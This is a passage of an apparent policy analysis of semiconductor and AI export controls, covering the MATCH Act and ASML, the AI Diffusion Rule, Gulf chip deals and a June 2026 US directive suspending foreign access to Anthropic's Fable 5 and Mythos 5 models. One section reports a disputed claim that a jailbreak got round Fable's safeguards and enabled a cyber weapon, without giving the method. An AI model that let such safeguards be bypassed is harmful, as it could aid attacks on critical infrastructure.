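During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated export controls through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It began work in Paris in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO. Members kept common lists of restricted goods, and a company that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc generally needed every member's consent.

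CoCom members shared an adversary, and many of them depended on American aid and troops. The Battle Act, a 1951 American law, provided for ending aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents made exceptions instead of cutting off aid. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway violated CoCom's controls by secretly supplying the Soviet Union with equipment for milling quieter submarine propellers.

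CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Its 42 members agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each decides for itself whether to license a sale. Adding an item to a list requires consensus, so Russia, as a member, can block it. According to The National Law Review, the European Commission has referred to reports that Russia blocked controls on emerging technologies. Members therefore can't easily add new chipmaking equipment to the lists, and those who want to control it have to agree among themselves.

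The United States tried to coordinate its controls on chipmaking equipment with the Netherlands and Japan. The Dutch had kept EUV lithography machines out of China since 2019. The United States restricted its own equipment exports to China in October 2022, and in January 2023 the three governments reached an understanding that they never published. That July, Japan began to require licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and in September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines. Neither country's 2023 rules named China.

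The understanding didn't cover ASML's older immersion machines or stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing equipment they had already sold. In October 2023 Washington began requiring American licences to ship two of the older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and the NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories, on the basis of the machines' American content. The Dutch government brought both models under its own licensing in September 2024. Amuse on X sees this as evidence that Washington can get allies to act without a new law.

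In December 2024, the US extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment but exempted the Netherlands, Japan and some other allies. The exemption was a reward for governments that had their own controls, and the US could withdraw it if they weakened those controls.

### South Korea, Taiwan and the European Union

South Korea and Taiwan coordinate with Washington more through their companies' compliance with American rules than through agreements. When the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, it used the foreign direct product rule to cover Korean memory too. Samsung and SK Hynix also have large memory factories in China that need American equipment. In 2025 BIS replaced the open-ended permission for those factories with approvals for 2026 only. Washington can ask for something in return each time the approvals come up for renewal.

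TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, when the United States applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei's chip designs. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own control list, so Taiwanese companies now need a government permit to supply them. Taiwanese controls help the United States because Taiwanese prosecutors can enforce them with local evidence.

The European Union has worked around the deadlock at Wassenaar. Its dual-use list normally follows the international regimes, but the European Commission can also add items that member states have separately committed to control. The first EU-only entries, added in 2025, covered quantum computers and chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. A second group took effect on 20 November 2026 and includes data-centre chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 and a performance density of at least 5.92, the same density figure as in the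 American rule.

The European limits are still somewhat looser. For example, a chip with a TPP of 5,000 and a die area of 1,250 square millimetres has a performance density of 4. Its TPP exceeds the American limit of 4,800, but neither European entry covers it.

The 2026 equipment entries probably matter more than the chip entries, because European companies make few AI processors. The equipment entries cover certain tools for depositing metals one atomic layer at a time, four types of equipment used with EUV lithography, and two types of wafer-cleaning equipment. National authorities still grant the licences, so one member state could apply the list more strictly than another.

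In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a declaration that sets up a broader and looser form of cooperation. It commits its signatories to securing the supply chain for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed it at the start, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026. The Netherlands attended the first meeting but didn't sign that day. The declaration may lead to joint investment, but it imposes no licence requirements, so it can't prevent backfilling.

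### What the MATCH Act would require

The MATCH Act has two main texts, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). Both would require the Commerce and State Departments to identify the equipment and Chinese factories that need controls, negotiate with the allies that make such equipment, and extend American controls to allies that haven't complied by a deadline.

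Under the Senate bill, equipment qualifies if no adversary country makes it in sufficient volume and of comparable quality. Sufficient volume means enough to meet 75 per cent of those countries' demand. Comparable quality means that advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use the adversary's tool as the market leader's. The bill also names some equipment, including all immersion DUV machines and the tools that make the vertical connections through silicon that high-bandwidth memory needs.

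The controls on this equipment would apply to all of China. Existing factories there would be exempt if their owners are headquartered outside the adversary countries, which would protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants. Stricter controls would apply to Chinese factories that make advanced chips and to every factory of certain named companies. Supporters say covering every factory would stop those companies from buying machines for an older factory and later moving them to an advanced one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports.

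| Provision | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| How officials review licence applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Chinese companies covered at all their factories | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong, Huawei and toolmakers | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC where already restricted, and toolmakers |
| What triggers unilateral controls | Officials certify that diplomacy has failed and delay would harm national security | Officials don't certify that every ally has complied |
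| Expiry | None | After five years |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline under the Senate text would be 30 May 2027, or 28 August with the full extension. Under the House text, it would be 28 August, or 27 October with the extension. Under either text, officials can grant an extension only if the ally is taking concrete, verifiable steps towards equivalent controls.

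If coordination fails, the United States can act alone and extend its controls to foreign machines that have even a little American content, or that contain a chip presumably made with American technology or equipment. Almost every modern machine contains such a chip. The Commerce Department could also act indirectly by restricting what foreign toolmakers may do with essential American components.

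The Senate text leaves officials more room to avoid a confrontation. They must certify either that an ally has complied or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would materially undermine national security, but the bill doesn't specify what happens if they can't honestly certify either. Under the House text, the controls follow unless officials certify that every ally has complied. But the House text also states that nothing in it directs officials to adopt unilateral controls that allies don't match, which seems intended to protect American toolmakers from backfilling.

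Servicing includes repairs, spare-part installation, software updates, training and remote advice. The Senate bill would require a licence for servicing at covered factories and direct officials to deny the licence. Eastland reports that the version headed for the defence bill would require companies to get American permission to service restricted tools, but would not ban servicing outright. Its effect depends on whether BIS reviews those applications under a presumption of denial.

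The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April 2026. In July, Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim submitted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and the committee chairmen have now cleared it for inclusion along with other export-control bills. Congress hadn't released the final text by 4 December, so it was still unclear which deadline it contained. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a Dutch news report, predicts a vote in mid-December and says the measure has almost no chance of being defeated while it stays attached to the defence bill. The White House could still seek changes, and Amuse on X cites reports that it has asked for a version limited to equipment for advanced chips.

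### The arguments for and against the bill

The MATCH Act's sponsors want to stop Chinese companies from getting around American controls by buying from allied suppliers, and to end the disadvantage those controls create for American toolmakers. Moolenaar also argues that the bill is in ASML's interest. He predicts in IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that China will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

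The Dutch government objects mainly to the bill's claim of authority over Dutch companies. Its foreign ministry said that each country is responsible for its own export controls and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", in a statement reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026). It prefers to judge applications case by case, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten has called the bill "extremely unwise" and plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. He has also announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026).

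The European Commission backs the Dutch. Its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said on 30 November that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He added that Europe's existing controls had no leakage. That may be true of the items Europe controls, but the sponsors object to the machines and services it still allows. France has said that all of the EU's trade instruments remain available, and Germany, whose companies make essential parts for ASML, has also objected.

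Japan seems to have objected less publicly than the Netherlands, though its companies have at least as much to lose. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, and controls on immersion machines would also cover Nikon. But Japan relies on American protection against China. Freedom Bunker summarises an argument from the Center for European Policy Analysis that Europe's main security problem is Russia, and that European governments doubt Washington's commitment to dealing with it. Japan may therefore find it easier than the Netherlands to accept the same request to restrict trade with China.

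China's Ministry of Commerce warned in April that the bill would disrupt the international trade order, and promised to protect Chinese companies. IO+ reports that under decrees China adopted this year, a foreign company can face severe penalties for breaking a contract to obey another country's sanctions. ASML could then face American penalties for servicing a machine in China and Chinese penalties for refusing to. China could also restrict exports of more of the minerals it refines.

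### ASML's sales and China's stock of machines

ASML earned €9.52 billion in China in 2025, or 29.1 per cent of its total sales. Some reports put the share at a third, probably because they count only new machines. If so, servicing and upgrades in China brought in about €1.4 billion, slightly above the usual estimate of $1 billion to $1.5 billion for service revenue. ASML expects China's share to fall to about 20 per cent in 2026, which would be €6.5 billion at 2025's level of total sales.

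The bill would put only part of ASML's revenue from China at risk, since the company could still sell some older machines there and supply foreign-owned factories. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, IO+ reports. That seems high for servicing alone. Servicing and upgrades brought in 25.1 per cent of ASML's worldwide sales in 2025, so well over half of that work would have to be in China. Dassen's estimate may also include lost machine sales.

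ASML mainly argues in public that the bill would speed up China's development of rival machines. Chinese toolmakers would gain captive customers, while ASML and its competitors would have less income for research. But the earlier objection about Huawei also applies here. China was already paying for substitutes, and customers can't switch to a scanner that nobody in China can yet make in volume. Protection from foreign competition probably helps Chinese toolmakers most with machines they already make fairly well.

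Chinese chipmakers have also prepared for a ban. They accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, and IO+ puts their purchases of DUV machines at more than $13 billion between 2024 and early 2026. The Hindustan Times article cites one estimate that they now have at least 340 of these machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

According to IO+, China's two main memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have enough machines for three years of expansion, but yields at factories that lost ASML's maintenance would fall within 12 to 18 months. A ban on new sales might therefore have little effect on these companies before late 2029. If ASML stopped servicing their machines in October 2027, their yields would begin to fall between late 2028 and spring 2029.

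CXMT's planned expansion in high-bandwidth memory runs to the end of 2028, so a ban on new lithography machines would probably come too late to prevent it. Restrictions on servicing or on the tools for stacking memory could affect it sooner, so the softer servicing provision may be a larger concession than it looks. The negotiating period would also give Chinese companies several more months to buy machines, though both texts require officials to report their efforts to prevent stockpiling before they can extend the period.

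Ending maintenance also has risks, because Chinese engineers could take the machines apart, copy some components and hire ASML's local staff. A pseudonymous lithography specialist quoted in the Hindustan Times article expects a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, to take over the machines and collect their data. That could teach China a lot about maintaining older scanners, but China still couldn't easily reproduce their optics.

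The bill could also affect ordinary industries. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to expand that production. Restricting only factories that make advanced chips would avoid much of this harm, but companies could then move machines from other factories to the restricted ones.

### American chip sales and Dutch machines

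The Dutch accuse Washington of asking allies for a sacrifice it won't make itself. According to Global Times, Dutch trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma pointed out that American companies may still sell some advanced AI chips to China, and told parliament, "That doesn't add up." The United States still has a policy of reviewing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case.

Supporters of the bill can reply that a machine is more dangerous than a chip. An H200 adds a fixed amount of compute, whereas a lithography machine can help make chips for many years, and a later American government can't take it back. This is a good reason to control machines more strictly, but it doesn't explain why the United States should sell chips that add to China's compute immediately while it threatens the Netherlands over machines whose effects come later.

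The charge also matters in the negotiations. A Dutch minister who accepts the American request has to tell voters that the security risk justifies losing billions of euros in exports. That is hard to argue while Washington approves H200 sales on condition that it collects a 25 per cent tariff. The defence bill would partly address the charge by barring sales of the newer Blackwell chips, but it would leave the H200 policy in place.

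### Whether a threat brings allies into line

American pressure on the Netherlands worked in 2019, when ASML was about to ship its first EUV machine to China. The machine had too little American content for Washington to block it directly, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch government let the export licence lapse. It made the decision under its own law, about a single product, after seeing evidence of the risk.

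A public order to foreign companies worked much less well in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment based on American technology for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany told their companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan lifted the restrictions within five months. The European governments wanted the gas and the jobs, and they saw the order as an attack on their sovereignty, which is the same argument the Dutch are making now.

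Controls can also lead foreign companies to design out American parts. After the United States tightened its satellite export rules in 1999, Thales Alenia Space of France sold satellites advertised as free of restricted American components, and Chinese rockets launched some of them. ASML would find this harder because it would have to replace parts that took decades to develop. Even if it did, the MATCH Act could cover its machines because of the chips inside them. Under this wide definition, allies have little to gain legally from replacing American parts, though doing so would still weaken Washington's practical leverage, and they could resist the controls politically sooner than they could replace the parts.

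The bill's penalty gives the Netherlands a surprisingly weak incentive to comply. Suppose the controls would cost ASML sales worth Y. If the Dutch government adopts them, ASML loses Y. If it refuses, ASML loses the same Y when Washington imposes them, but only with probability p, so the expected loss is

p × Y

If p, the probability of enforcement, is 0.7, refusing costs the Netherlands 30 per cent less on average than complying. Counting only lost sales, it does better by refusing unless enforcement is certain. As we would expect from this calculation, Sjoerdsma has said that if the bill passes, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU.

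Complying has advantages that the formula leaves out. The Netherlands would keep control over its licences, and ASML would avoid a conflict between Dutch and American law. Washington could also offer trade concessions, joint investment or protection against Chinese retaliation. The U.S. Senate text calls an agreement with positive incentives the best and most sustainable path, but it doesn't fund any incentives. Such offers would probably influence the Dutch decision more than a shorter deadline would.

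Amuse on X argues that the bill could prevent a good agreement. Jetten might offer to end servicing immediately at China's most advanced factories and let American officials verify it, in exchange for continued case-by-case licensing at older ones. That deal could limit China's AI chip production sooner than a full ban starting in late 2027, but the president might be unable to accept it because the bill requires allied controls to have the same practical effect as American ones. The usual reply is that a legal deadline makes the threat more believable. A deadline is most useful when an ally doubts that Washington will act at all, but Washington can also reduce that doubt by being equally strict about its own chip sales.

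## Which other countries may use American chips and models

Most countries neither develop frontier models nor make equipment the leaders can't do without, and the United States has to decide how much of its technology to sell them. If it sells chips freely, some will reach China, as they have through Malaysia and Thailand. If it rations them, buyers have a reason to turn to Chinese systems or build their own. Since January 2025 the United States has tried worldwide quotas, separate deals with Gulf states, a programme to promote AI exports and, for 18 days in June 2026, a ban on foreign use of two models. So far, rationing seems to have made other governments more eager to run AI on hardware they control, but it hasn't brought any of them noticeably closer to developing a frontier model.

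### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, and relaxed or tightened that requirement according to the country's tier.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | Generally free to import |
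| Middle | Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore and the Gulf states | Licences up to a national cap |
| Bottom | China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo | Effectively barred |

The national caps were "an unprecedented step", according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). The basic cap was 790 million TPP for the three years to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. If a country gave all of these chips to one developer, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about two months, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take almost ten. A middle-tier country could therefore have trained a model somewhat behind the leaders, but only by using its whole allowance on it.

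Each buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting towards the cap, which is plenty for a university. Companies could also apply for a higher limit as "verified end users". Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* explains that cloud providers seeking this status had to submit a plan for limiting Chinese equipment in their data centres, and that the big American ones had to keep at least half their compute in the United States.

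Rhodium infers that BIS wanted to keep the training of large models in the United States and trusted countries, and to tie other countries to American infrastructure before China could make enough chips to offer an alternative.

The rule also put the weights of some AI models on the control list for the first time, under a new entry, 4E091, which covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes an exception that let companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries send such weights anywhere except to arms-embargoed countries. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to some weights produced abroad on chips based on American technology. An Emirati company that trained a large closed model in Abu Dhabi could therefore have needed an American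 licence to copy it to a data centre in India.

Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models weaker than the best open-weight model. BIS thus accepted that withholding a model was pointless if anyone could download a better one.

### Objections and repeal

Middle-tier governments objected to the ranking as well as to the caps. The middle tier included seventeen EU members, among them Poland, Portugal and Austria. A German company could have imported chips freely but would have needed a licence to send them to its own data centre in Poland, although goods normally move freely within the EU. According to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, the European Commission said the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Senate that the rule had sent 120 countries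 the message that they couldn't necessarily count on American AI.

Nvidia and AMD argued that the caps would push these countries towards China. This argument was weak for chips in 2025 and still is, because Huawei can't meet demand even in China. It was stronger for models, because a country can download as many copies of a Chinese open-weight model as it likes. But some AI companies publicly supported the rule, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025).

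On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The rule was formally repealed only in November 2026, by the remote-access rule, which states that it "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA.

The administration still restricts sales. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences for advanced chips, and the November rule added five. The new list is much shorter than the old middle tier, has no national caps and includes no EU members.

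The Commerce Department had attempted a broader replacement earlier in the year. In late February 2026 it sent other agencies a draft that would have set requirements by order size, as Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* reports. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval. Orders of 200,000 or more in one country would have required negotiations between governments and investment by the buyer in American AI infrastructure. The department withdrew the draft within weeks.

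### The Gulf agreements and the AI exports programme

That draft was partly an attempt to turn the administration's Gulf deals into a general policy. During President Trump's visit to the region in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. At about 750 H100s per megawatt, the campus could power 3.75 million H100s, or 75 times the Diffusion Rule's basic cap for a whole country. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because the old rule let approved companies exceed the cap and most of the campus hasn't been built yet.

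Actual approvals have been smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Even if each chip had only 36,000 TPP, like the older B200, each company's full allotment would total about 1.3 billion TPP, well above the old three-year cap.

The two governments made financial and political concessions in return for this access. Tom's Hardware cites reports that they had to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in the United States. The UAE also accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. These terms give Washington more influence over each buyer than a quota would, but few countries can meet them. Kenya would have had the same basic cap as the UAE under the Diffusion Rule,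 whereas a dollar-for-dollar condition would double the cost of any data centre it built.

The American AI exports programme is meant for a wider group of countries. An executive order of July 2025 directed the Commerce Department to invite consortia of companies to propose complete packages, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. The government would support these packages with diplomacy and finance. The programme's purpose is to "drive adoption of American AI systems" around the world, in the words of the AI Action Plan, quoted in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026).

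A country that buys such a package gets access to near-frontier AI, and perhaps some data centres, but it may not be able to keep either running if the US government objects. The programme therefore spreads adoption, and some ability to run models, without making the world more multipolar. Its success depends on buyers trusting the United States not to cut them off, and many lost that trust in June 2026.

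### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected organisations. About 150 of these, in more than 15 countries, were using it to look for software flaws in energy, water, health and telecommunications systems, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*.

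At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person, meaning anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. This included foreign persons in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. By midnight, Anthropic had disabled both models for everyone.

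Anthropic responded to a ban on foreign users by withdrawing access worldwide because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not their nationality. Many customers also reach the model through other software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a company that had built Fable into an internal tool would have had to work out which of its staff and contractors could send requests to the model, even indirectly.

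The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown the government a jailbreak (a way around Fable's safeguards). He said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The government presented its evidence orally, so outsiders can't tell which account is more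 accurate.

The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, so the exemption did little for allied governments. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access to Fable with tighter safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two sides had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

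The settlement left no rule that other developers could follow. Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) points out that the government and Anthropic reached it through private letters and did not publish what had triggered the ban or what ended it. The government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to release its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). These events support the argument in Kahn's *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* (2026) that the United States now licensed frontier AI without admitting it.

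### Whether using a model is an export

The letter was an "is-informed" notice, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies its two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. That section fits a ban on Chinese users reasonably well but is a strange basis for cutting off Canadian users.

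The harder legal problem is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might control:

- **The weights.** These are technology in the ordinary sense, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. A control on them would affect mainly foreign staff who work with them directly.
- **Particular outputs.** Working code for a cyberattack might count as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item.
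- **Any access to the running model.** This is what the letter covered, and it has the least support in earlier practice.

BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software wasn't an export if the provider transferred no technology or source code. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. This applies only if the technology is "released", and a Fable user sees only the model's answers.

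The government could reply that a model's answers reveal enough to copy it through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that engineers can also partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export under the regulations. If the possibility of difficult reverse engineering doesn't make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

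Harvard Law Review also suggests that BIS couldn't easily have used the Diffusion Rule's entry for model weights because BIS had rescinded the rule in May 2025. In fact, BIS had only stopped enforcing the rule by then. The entry would hardly have helped anyway, since it covered weights and not access to models.

Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's authority. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. The November 2026 rule doesn't settle it either, because it restricts the chips in a data centre rather than the use of a particular model.

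### How allied governments reacted

The G7 leaders met at Évian in France three days after the letter. President Macron welcomed America's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist". Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports that he warned that American companies would lose value if Washington could switch off access at will, and that he promised more money for French AI. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their infrastructure.

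Some delegations discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with Lutnick. Brasil 247's *Macron articula alternativa ao bloqueio de Trump a modelos de IA* describes a version in which governments and national cybersecurity agencies would vet organisations before they received access. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set AI rules. The summit produced nothing binding, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026).

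European politicians as far apart as Gabriel Attal and Geert Wilders called for AI sovereignty, but the practical harm was much smaller than the reaction suggested. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that GPT-5.5 remained available and could do most of the same work, and that European governments hadn't yet built American models deeply into their services. Organisations that had been using Mythos to find flaws probably lost the most, because they had no equally good replacement.

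### Why a control on models needs the absence of a substitute

A user denied a model loses only the difference between that model and the best one still available. Epoch AI's scores from mid-August 2026 give a rough idea of how large that difference is. The best American model scored 162.48, and the frontier was rising by about 14 points a year.

| Who refuses to supply | Best model left | Points lost | Months of progress lost |
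|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic or OpenAI alone | The other's, above 160 | Less than 2.5 | About 2 or less |
| All American developers | Kimi K3, 157.33 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| All American and Chinese developers | Mistral Medium 3.5, 142.51 | 20 | 17 |

A ban on one company's models therefore achieves little unless Washington also restricts its American rivals, which it did only partly in June. Banning all American models would still set other countries back by less than half a year. Setting them back much further would require the United States and China to both withhold near-frontier models, and even then they couldn't take back weights that users have already downloaded.

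The gap between models can be larger in a particular skill than in overall scores. Kimi K3, for example, was much further behind the best American models at exploiting browser flaws than in general ability, so withholding those models would have denied an attacker more capability in that area than the table implies. The advantage may not last, since Z.ai's GLM-5.3 later did well at hacking, but a few months can be enough to fix many of the flaws.

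Opponents of controls on models doubt that such controls can work for long. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as machines that inspectors can count by serial number. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) expects users to get around any single point of control and recommends several layers, including limits on access to running models. Past controls on encryption lend these doubts some support. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s, but the methods spread through publications and open-source software, and by 2000 it had largely dropped the restrictions.

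Woodward and Rogoyski answer that a control can do harm even if it fails slowly, because a country shut out for months during rapid progress is worse off. That seems right, especially for cyber defence. A control on foreign users can also stop competitors from distilling a model, even while a slightly weaker substitute is available. But neither point does much to support a ban that applies equally to a Chinese laboratory and a German water company.

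### Deploying models and training them

Woodward and Rogoyski distinguish control over deployment from the ability to train frontier models. A government controls deployment if it can run a capable model on domestic hardware, under its own law, even when foreign suppliers withdraw. They estimate that a basic version of this capacity costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs a few million more. Training a single frontier model may cost one to three billion dollars by late 2027, and that cost keeps rising.

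A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 AI chips. If each group serves 500 people at once, 10,000 simultaneous users need 20 groups, or 1,280 chips. At $40,000 each, including a share of the server, the chips would cost about $51 million before electricity and staff. If they were H100s, the purchase would total about 20 million TPP, small enough for the Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders. The government would then depend on American hardware instead of an American model. That may be a worthwhile change, because Washington can switch off access to a model overnight but can't easily disable chips that are already abroad.

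A fallback can be worthwhile even for a customer who prefers American models. Suppose that an American model is worth G more each year than the alternative, that q is the yearly chance of losing access, and that a sudden loss would cost C. Relying on the American model makes sense if

G > q × C

Suppose G is $10 million, q is 0.2 and C is $60 million. The expected loss is $12 million, which exceeds G, so the customer should switch. Suppose also that a tested fallback costs $3 million a year and reduces C to $15 million. The fallback and the remaining expected loss then total $6 million, so the customer does better by keeping both the American model and the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski similarly advise using at least two independent suppliers and storing the weights of an open model locally. In this case the American developer keeps its customer, but the US government loses most of its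 leverage.

Falling back on Chinese open-weight models also has political risks. China could stop its companies from publishing their best models. The United States has considered restricting Chinese open-weight models, which could put both of an ally's options under American influence. Neither decision would affect weights already on a government's own servers, though these slowly become outdated.

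### National and pooled programmes

Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. The UAE and Japan account for over two-thirds of disclosed investment, according to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary of the *Sovereign AI Index*, which CNAS published in April 2026. About 70 per cent of projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. CNAS concluded that when countries build national data centres to escape American cloud companies, this mostly shifts their dependence to another layer of American technology.

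| Place | Main plans | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | Falcon models, five-gigawatt campus | American chips and export terms |
| Saudi Arabia | More than $100 billion for Humain, 2,200 megawatts of data centres | American technology rules |
| EU | €200 billion investment target, four or five large shared data centres | Imported chips, expensive electricity |
| India | Sarvam's models in Indian languages, a supercomputer financed by the UAE | Foreign capital and chips |
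| Kenya | Data centres running on geothermal power | Foreign platforms and hardware |

Britain shows how far a fairly rich country can get. The government has committed £2 billion to expand public compute twentyfold by 2030, and a consortium plans to release an open-weight national model in late 2026. The country's main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia processors about as fast as H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, they could complete the final training run of a model like Kimi K2.5 in about a month. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take 18 months, and one the size of Grok 4's would take more than seven years.

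In principle, Britain already has enough public compute to train a model comparable to the best Chinese model of January 2026. It hasn't produced one, probably because developers also need compute for experiments, good data and an experienced team, and because researchers in many fields share the public compute. More chips alone may not bring countries like Britain much closer to the frontier.

The EU hopes to get further by pooling resources. Each of its planned "gigafactories" would have about 100,000 AI chips, enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month if they were H100s. But five together would have fewer chips than the 550,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 2. AI Frontiers reports that the EU has scaled down these plans and repeatedly delayed a law to support them. It suggests that middle powers could share costs, as European governments did for the Eurofighter jet, and that Europe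 could gain leverage by hosting data centres for American developers that are short of compute. Hosting them would mean giving up independence, but cutting Europe off would then do more harm to the United States.

### Whether denial has promoted diffusion

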